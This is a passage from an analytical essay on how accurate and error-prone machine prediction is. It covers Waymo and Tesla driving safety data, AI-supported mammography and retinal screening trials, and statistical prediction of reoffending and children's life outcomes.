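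Insurance claims avoid this problem. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so modern safety equipment explains little of its lead.

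### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses where it drives, and its figures leave out freeways. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Weighting by district partly corrects for easier streets, but the mileage data don't make it possible to correct for the time of day. The results hold for the places and conditions recorded and may not carry over to a country road in winter.

Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its figures for airbags and serious injuries.

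Empty cars are a bigger complication, since nobody inside them can get hurt. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard. Among the more severe crashes that Jang studied, 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers injured someone. The share was 44% when the driverless car carried a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

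If that ratio held for all of Waymo's crashes, carrying a passenger on every mile would raise its injury rate by about half, and the 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 72%. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag are down by just as much. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the result, but empty cars still inflate the reduction in injuries.

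When a car is unsure, it can stop and ask a remote staff member a question. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles, and the rate per mile had not fallen since the previous quarter. The crash record therefore reflects both the software and its human helpers, and there are no published figures on how the software would perform alone.

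Streetsblog USA complains instead that the human record is far too low a standard. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive people too, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

### School buses and federal inquiries

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. One car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. None of the Austin cases involved a collision.

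Waymo updated its software by mid-November 2025 and announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars in December, but the violations continued. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened afterwards. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

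Some errors came from remote staff rather than the software. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one case, based on preliminary findings by federal investigators. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had its signals on. An employee in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The article adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

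Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. It may be right, since it reports thousands of encounters with school buses each week, but a fair test would need to measure how often human drivers pass the same buses. The violations do show that cars with a low crash rate can still have a specific fault that persists after a repair.

A Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo says its model shows that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Federal investigators are examining whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at that hour, which Waymo's model does not cover.

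Some failures never appear in crash statistics. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. One unusual condition affected the whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers would have made their mistakes separately.

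### Tesla

Much less is known about Tesla. Most of its cars use software that steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert and take over when needed. Tesla reported one crash per 6.4 million miles driven with this software in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a US average of about one per 700,000 miles.

The ninefold gap does not measure the software's safety. Tesla's drivers used the system heavily on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and its cars are newer than average. Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure included milder ones reported to the police. Above all, the human driver prevents some crashes that the software would have caused.

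Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car. IIHS noted in July 2026 that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, which makes it impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash. Reports of individual Tesla crashes therefore can't be used to calculate a rate comparable with Waymo's.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes progress in the field as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He says each further nine, a tenfold cut in failures, takes about the same work as the one before.

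If each nine costs an amount of work C and a team does an amount E every year, it gains Et/C nines in t years. Its failure rate is then

p(t) = 10^(−Et/C)

which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The failure rate never stops falling, and it halves every 0.3·C/E years. Karpathy's claim thus explains why driverless cars arrived slowly without implying any plateau.

Karpathy estimated that Tesla added two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. That would mean the failure rate halved every six to nine months, faster than face recognition errors fell over most of their history. But driving had further to go. If an early car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and has to reach one per million miles, it needs five more nines. At Tesla's pace that would take 8 to 13 years, and for most of that time the car would be useless without a human driver.

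The Technium's *The March of Nines* also mentions a harsher version, in which each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. The failure rate is then inversely proportional to the total work done. If the first nine took a year of steady work, the second would take 10 years and the third 100. This progress would look like a plateau to anyone who watched for a decade, even though the failure rate had no lower limit.

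The essay estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion and will need at least another decade and another $25 billion before one person can look after 100,000 cars. If every nine cost the same and the first $25 billion bought five, the next would cost $5 billion. The estimate therefore assumes either that Waymo still has about as many nines to gain as it has already gained, or that the cost per nine rises steeply.

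The public record isn't enough to tell which version is right. Until 2020, disengagements fell roughly as the equal-work version predicts, but they are a poor measure, and Waymo's spending was not constant. Waymo's injury record starts only after the cars were good enough to drive alone, and it includes many crashes that other drivers caused.

### How reliable are human drivers?

In 2022 Alyssa Vance, a writer on AI, gave a related explanation of why driverless cars had lagged behind other uses of deep learning. Benchmarks measure average performance, but a car has to match people in the worst cases. Vance assumed that drivers make 100 decisions per mile, so one death per 100 million miles means one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. The best programs of the time for recognising handwritten digits were right about 99.9% of the time, and an unusually reliable text system reached 99.997%.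 Even the text system's error rate was about five orders of magnitude higher than drivers' rate of fatal mistakes.

The calculation helps explain why an impressive demonstration can be so far from a usable product, but it compares every wrong answer by the program with only the fatal mistakes by the driver. People often misjudge gaps and overlook signs, and usually no harm results.

Waymo's record allows a fairer comparison because the same kind of failure is counted for machines and people. At 100 decisions per mile, 271 million miles contain about 27 billion decisions. Waymo's three crashes with serious injuries or deaths amount to one per 9 billion decisions, while the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance amount to one per 470 million. By Vance's method, Waymo's cars now do better than people on serious crashes, as Vance expected machines to do eventually, at least on the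 streets where Waymo operates and with remote staff to help. It remains unproven that they do better on deaths alone.

A car can be much more reliable than the networks inside it because it checks its surroundings repeatedly and with several kinds of sensor. If a network misses a pedestrian in one image out of 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses the same person in three consecutive images is one in a billion. But the errors are often not independent. Something that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, and every car running the same software can make the same mistake.

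## Reading mammograms and retinal photographs

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray picture of the breast, so that one may notice a cancer the other overlooks. Software to help radiologists spot cancers has been available since 1998. Most American clinics adopted the first generation, but it didn't make their readings more accurate. The second, built on deep neural networks, helped radiologists find more cancers in a large randomised trial. Software for retinal photographs matched specialists on a test set in 2016, but results from clinics have been less impressive.

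### What screening programmes count

Sensitivity is the share of disease cases that a test finds, or one minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears, or one minus the false-alarm rate. After a false alarm in breast screening, a healthy woman has to come back for more images and sometimes a biopsy, in which doctors remove tissue to examine it.

Researchers have to wait to count the cancers that readers missed. They rely mostly on interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Longer follow-up gives more missed cancers time to appear. The American studies below followed women for at most a year and the Swedish trial for up to two years, so the Swedish sensitivities look lower.

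Breast cancer screening finds cancer in 0.6–0.8% of women and misses 15–35% of cancers, according to *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021). Some of the missed cancers were not visible on the mammogram. American clinics in the 2000s cleared about 91% of healthy women, but because cancer is so rare, they still recalled about 20 healthy women for every cancer they found.

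### Computer-aided detection

The first generation of software, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and leaves the radiologist to decide whether they matter. US regulators approved it in 1998. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%. The technology cost over $400 million a year.

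Tests on selected mammograms had looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. They caught 42% of these cancers with CAD and 32% without it. With CAD they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%.

In ordinary screening, with about five cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes would find half an extra cancer and recall about 70 more healthy women per 1,000 screened. The trade might seem more acceptable in a set where a quarter of the women have cancer.

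The first large test of CAD in practice used records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three American states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. The last row of the table covers the 107 radiologists in their study who read mammograms both with and without CAD.

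| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| 66 facilities, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The same radiologists, with and without | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

At the seven facilities, false alarms rose by about three women in every 100 and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed, at 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. There were an estimated 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found, close to the prediction from the test set. The gain in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but with so few cancer cases (156 after adoption), it could also be real.

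The later study makes a large benefit much less likely. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Neither study assigned CAD at random. Lehman and colleagues urged caution about the fall in sensitivity in the last row because it comes from a subgroup.

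Some of the evidence favored CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* described a 2008 comparison in which CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small rise in recalls. But a 2008 review of ten studies found significantly more recalls and no significant increase in cancers detected.

### Why the marks did not help

False marks caused most of the trouble. Under the most optimistic assumption Lehman and colleagues considered, for every 1,000 women screened, CAD would reveal one cancer that the radiologist had missed and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has correctly dismissed thousands of marks will probably dismiss the useful one too.

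Radiologists could also make the opposite mistake. CAD does not mark every cancer, and in an earlier experiment radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions if the software had left them unmarked. They may have taken the missing mark as a sign that the lesion was harmless. This would explain why sensitivity fell for radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, though the evidence is thin. Another large experiment found that the marks did not influence radiologists.

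CAD also tended to find less dangerous disease. In the 2003–2009 records, radiologists using it found more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000, against 0.9 without it), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, but they did not find more invasive cancer. Finding and treating the early cancers that would never have harmed the woman, as some would not, is called overdiagnosis. It counts as a success when performance is measured only by the number of cancers detected.

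### Deep networks on stored mammograms

By 2020 deep networks had replaced the older software in research. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that their network read stored mammograms from Britain and the United States better than human experts. Compared with the original readings, it cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the American set and 1.2 points in the British one. Two radiologists had read each British mammogram, and the 1.2-point reduction is relative to the first reader only. Compared with the second reader, or with the final decision after both readings, the researchers could show only that the network was not worse by more than a set margin.

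The American set covered about 3,100 women from one centre, and 22% of them had cancer within 27 months, so it was not typical of screening.

Freeman and colleagues reviewed the whole field for Britain's national screening committee a year later and were far less impressed. They found 12 studies worth including, none of which had tested a network's accuracy in actual screening. The results depended heavily on the kind of test:

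| Kind of test | Women | Women with cancer | Systems more accurate than one radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small laboratory studies | 1,086 | 520 | 5 of 5 |
| Three large studies of old screening records | 79,910 | 1,878 | 2 of 36 |

All 36 systems in the larger studies were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. Freeman and colleagues concluded that software was not specific enough to replace double reading.

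The larger studies were somewhat biased against the networks, however. Women in the old records had further tests only if a radiologist had recalled them. If a network flagged a cancer that the radiologists had missed, the study counted the flag as a false alarm unless the cancer was found during the follow-up period. Only a trial in which doctors act on the network's results can remove this bias, because nobody can go back and examine the women in the old records.

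### The Swedish trial

MASAI was the first randomised trial of such a network in a screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists also saw the program's marks.

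The results came out in three stages. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the first. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, summarises the second. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the third in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

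| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, second analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from the standard two readings per mammogram to an average of about 1.1, so only about one woman in eight still had two readers. For the rest, the program in effect replaced the second radiologist.

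The trial mainly tested whether this let more cancers through. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed. The difference comes to about 11 women in a trial of more than 100,000 and could be due to chance, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported it as an established reduction.

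The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The measured miss rate fell by a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared between screenings (interval cancers). In the AI group that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Nearly all the improvement comes from the 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, rather than from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers.

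In total, about 8.0 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the follow-up, compared with 6.8 in the other group. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers nearly equal, so most of the difference must be cancers that were still undetected in the other group. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused trouble.

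According to the position paper, the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These features make early detection likely but don't rule out overdiagnosis, since some small invasive tumours grow very slowly. The next screening round should help settle the question. If the program led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group.

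Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48). Both differences favor the AI group, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial measured how radiologists and the machine performed together, not the machine's own error rate. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking them.

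### The German programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists could choose for each woman whether to use the AI software, Vara MG. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

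The software tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

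Without the adjustment, the increase in cancers found was only about 8%, and radiologists recalled clearly more women with the software (44.5 per 1,000) than without (38.4). Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for mammograms already tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and got similar results by several methods. The correction is reasonable, but the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and Vara employees were among the researchers.

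PRAIM gives more evidence about why the new software succeeded where CAD had not. In the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times, radiologists changed their decision 1,077 times, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, while CAD made thousands of false marks for every additional cancer. The radiologists also had to reach their own judgement first, so a missing alert could not make them careless.

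Errors in the other direction were rare. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal, about 1% of all the cancers they found. A complete count of the software's misses would also require data on interval cancers, which the study had not yet reported.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. Radiologists didn't actually work this way, and they might behave differently if they saw only the difficult cases.

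As in the first wave, much of the increase was in the earliest-stage disease. Ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the additional cancers. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing the machine as a reader in its own right, by comparing two radiologists with one radiologist plus a network. The radiologist and network together found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women, a much smaller gain than in the other two studies.

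### Cancers that nobody can see

The networks themselves may be close to a plateau. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms, the older of which was used in the Swedish trial. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, so it missed about half as many. But it gave the top score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

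An upgrade like this makes the program a better substitute for a radiologist but doesn't help it find cancers that radiologists miss. A developer who measured progress only on cancers found at screening would see the error rate halve.

The paper also lists the overall accuracy of four systems on data from the Norwegian programme, measured as the chance that a system scores a random mammogram with cancer higher than a random one without. All four fall between 0.921 and 0.928, which the paper suggests may be about the most that software can achieve alone.

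Such close agreement between separately developed systems suggests a common limit, and an obvious candidate is that some cancers can't be seen on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. Even knowing that these women had developed cancer, the radiologists saw nothing abnormal in 82 of the cases (69%). Some of these tumours may have been too small to show, or may not yet have existed, in which case no reader could have found them.

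The error floor could still be lower for machines than for people. The Norwegian figure of about 45% is higher than the 31% of Swiss interval cancers that were visible in hindsight, so the program may respond to signs that radiologists don't recognise. But the women came from different countries, and a high risk score doesn't locate a tumour. The program also gives its top score to many healthy women.

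### Retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, and trained graders look for it in photographs. Johnson (2018) collected results for programs and specialists in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, a page by AI Impacts. The table restates them as error rates.

| Program or people | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
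| First program, 1996 | 11.6% | 16.5% |
| 2007 | 14% | 23% |
| 2013 | 3% | 41% |
| 2016, another team | 6% | 28% |
| Google, late 2016 | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 18% | 5% |

The last program is the deep network that Gulshan and colleagues built at Google. It beat the other 2016 program on both kinds of error, so a different threshold can't explain its lead. It missed far less disease than the average ophthalmologist but raised slightly more false alarms. Johnson judged it on par with the eight ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs.

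Johnson estimates that programs took "around ten years" to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates on the page, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The results don't show steady improvement over either period. The 1996 program had fewer false alarms than any later one in the table until Google's, and fewer misses than the 2007 program. The teams used different photographs and sometimes different definitions of disease, so the early results are not directly comparable. Still, the table supports a long period without clear progress, followed by a large improvement when deep networks arrived.

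The comparison also covers only specialists, so it doesn't show when programs passed less skilled graders. Researchers scored the specialists against the pooled opinion of several experts.

Good test results did not guarantee that a program would be useful in a clinic. When Beede and colleagues studied Google's software in Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often had to take photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. A sensitivity figure that excludes rejected photographs does not account for the patients affected, who may have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes are healthy.

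In a test on 30,000 patients in England, reported in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Heydon, Egan and colleagues grouped technical failures with positive results. This is safer for patients, but every bad photograph then reduces the time the software is supposed to save.

The accuracy of commercial programs also varies far more than Google's result suggests. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. Even the most sensitive program missed 14% of the disease, more than five times the share that Google's network missed on its own test set. The patients, cameras and answer keys were different, so this doesn't show that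 programs got worse. But a clinic can't infer one program's accuracy from another's published results.

### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

For mammograms, the five-year prediction was wrong. In 2021, when it fell due, Freeman and colleagues found that 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. The ten-year prediction was closer to right. By 2026 a randomised trial had shown that a program could replace the second reader in most cases, at least in one Swedish screening programme. But a radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial, and neither it nor PRAIM tested a program working alone.

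The advice to stop training radiologists has proved less sound than the forecast about accuracy. Eisemann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that screening programmes were short of radiologists and expected the workload to grow because new guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. In 2026 the Swedish researchers still gave staff shortages as a reason to adopt the software, according to ecancer.

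A 44% cut in readings could eventually reduce the number of radiologists that screening needs. So far, programmes have too few people to read their mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues say guidelines must first define when software may replace a human reader and who is legally responsible if it misses a cancer.

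## Predicting reoffending and life outcomes

Researchers and courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a family will lose its home or a teenager will do well at school. Much of a child's future does not show in the child's records, and in most tests, complex methods have predicted these kinds of outcomes little better than a formula that uses a few facts. Since 2023, researchers have also tried large neural networks on the records of whole countries, but the gains over older methods have mostly been modest.

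### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Its staff visited the families' homes and interviewed parents, teachers and, later, the children. In 2017 the organisers held back the newest data, from age 15, and invited other researchers to predict six outcomes: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken job training.

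Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report the results. Teams received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, plus the outcomes at 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the others, and 160 teams sent in valid predictions. The score was

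R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

with both sums taken over the same families. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every child, and at 0.05 it is 2.5% smaller.

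Salganik and colleagues compared these entries with a simple formula that used four facts chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this formula, and many were worse.

Predictions can be useful despite a low R², especially for rare events. Only about 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying*. Suppose four fifths of families have a 3% risk of eviction and the rest have an 18% risk, and a program calculates each family's risk exactly. Its R² would be only about 0.06. Such a program could help a city decide where to offer advice on rent, but it could not identify which families would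 lose their homes.

The teams used many different methods, yet they made similar predictions and erred on the same children. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. The hardest cases were children with unusually high or low grades and families that had been through an eviction or job loss. When the data barely distinguish one family from another, any sensible program predicts close to the average for all of them, so every program misses the unusual ones. Averaging the entries hardly helped, because averaging only cancels errors that differ. But all the teams had the same data, so their shared errors could come from what the survey left out as well as from chance.

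### Hundreds more outcomes

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, 2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and the median R² was 0.03. They also fitted a formula that used only the most informative fact. The median gain over that formula was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the formula did better than the model their procedure selected.

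Some outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But even for these outcomes, more complex models added little. For height, the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and adding height at age nine raised it to 0.62, the same as the best of the thousands of models.

These results come from about 2,100 families and standard methods, so a larger data set or newer method might do better. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other studies with similar results, in which a single variable, or only information about a neighbourhood or school district, was competitive with complex predictors.

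### Reoffending

COMPAS is one of the most widely used programs for judging how likely an American defendant is to reoffend. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS turns answers to 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, into risk scores from 1 to 10. Its developers built COMPAS in the 1990s from an older checklist called the LSI-R.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against 400 people recruited online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Each description gave five facts, such as age and number of past offences. The people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

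Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, replied that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only the most useful facts and learned after each guess whether they were right, whereas a judge may never find out. Nearly half the defendants had reoffended, so ignoring the base rate reduced accuracy only a little. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and then changed these conditions. The table shows their results for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The last column shows the accuracy of always answering no.

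| Prediction | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | New formula | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

People were much less accurate than COMPAS at predicting violent crime, mainly because they overestimated the risk. COMPAS was 89% accurate, but predicting that no defendant would have a new arrest for violence would have been just as accurate, since only 11% did. Its ranking of defendants by risk is therefore more informative than its accuracy for violent crime.

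Programs also did better than people when more information was available. In a test in another state, people without feedback saw 15 facts about each former offender. The half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who reoffended, only slightly more than the 50% expected from a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by a formula that Lin and colleagues had fitted.

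The reply shows that formulas can beat untrained people under realistic conditions. The most accurate predictor in these tests was logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than deep learning, so the results don't show that complex formulas beat simple ones. *Violent Recidivism*, a follow-up of only 100 mentally disordered offenders, likewise concluded that age, gender, and history of crime and substance abuse could replace elaborate risk tools.

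Accuracy depends so much on the base rate that figures from different decades can't form an error curve like the one for Switchboard. COMPAS, for example, is 65% or 89% accurate depending on the crime. Comparing tools on the same defendants is safer. In one such comparison, the formula from 2020 was wrong in 32% of cases and a tool from the 1990s in 35%, a reduction in errors of less than a tenth. Even that may come more from fitting the formula to local cases than from any advance in method.

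Psychology as a whole has a longer record. *Is psychological science progressing?* examines explained variance, the same kind of measure as R², in articles from 1956 to 2022 and argues that psychologists have not become better at predicting. This is only indirect evidence of a plateau, because the articles cover different questions and explaining data already collected is easier than forecasting.

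These tests also score predictions against faulty data. They mostly count new arrests rather than new crimes, so if someone reoffends without getting caught, a prediction of no crime counts as correct.

### Two people with the same record

Suppose two nine-year-olds give identical answers to a survey. At 15, one has a grade average of 3.5 and the other 2.5. A program that uses only the survey answers must predict the same grade average for both. The best prediction is 3.0, which is off by 0.5 for each child, so the average squared error is 0.25. If the program predicts 3.2, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49, and the average rises to 0.29.

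Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide all prediction error in this way:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, which is 0.25 in the example. It corresponds to the floor c in the learning curve. Learning error comes from predicting something other than the average outcome for those people, and here it is 0.2², or 0.04. Better methods and more examples can remove only the learning error.

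The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no predictions. If 35 of 100 defendants with identical records reoffend, a program does best by answering no for all of them, and it is wrong 35% of the time. This minimum error rate depends on which facts the program has, so a new fact can lower it. Suppose one more question separates the defendants into a group of 70, of whom 14 reoffend, and a group of 30, of whom 21 do. The program can now answer no for the larger group and yes for the smaller one, making 14 + 9 = 23 errors instead of 35.

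In practice, nobody can measure the floor by looking for people with identical records. Even if each of the 12,942 facts in the Fragile Families data had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the survey had missed. They mostly chose children whose grades were much higher or lower than the winning program had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

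Some of the causes arose after the children were surveyed at age nine, so the survey could not have recorded them. One girl had a happy, stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and the girl began to fail at school. A boy who took his classes online had a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. That term he was working in the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother made him come upstairs.

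Other causes already existed, but the survey had not recorded them. One girl's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school every morning, and she reached 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. The survey had also recorded some facts too coarsely. Another girl's mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The girl described their relationship as "not very close", the most negative answer available, so a program could not tell her from children with much milder problems.

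There were also too few examples to learn from. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 facts to 1,000, a program that considered them only singly and in pairs would have to estimate 500,500 effects from 2,121 children. Following more children would reduce learning error without lowering the error floor. Collecting more facts would lower the floor, but the program would then have even more effects to estimate from the same children.

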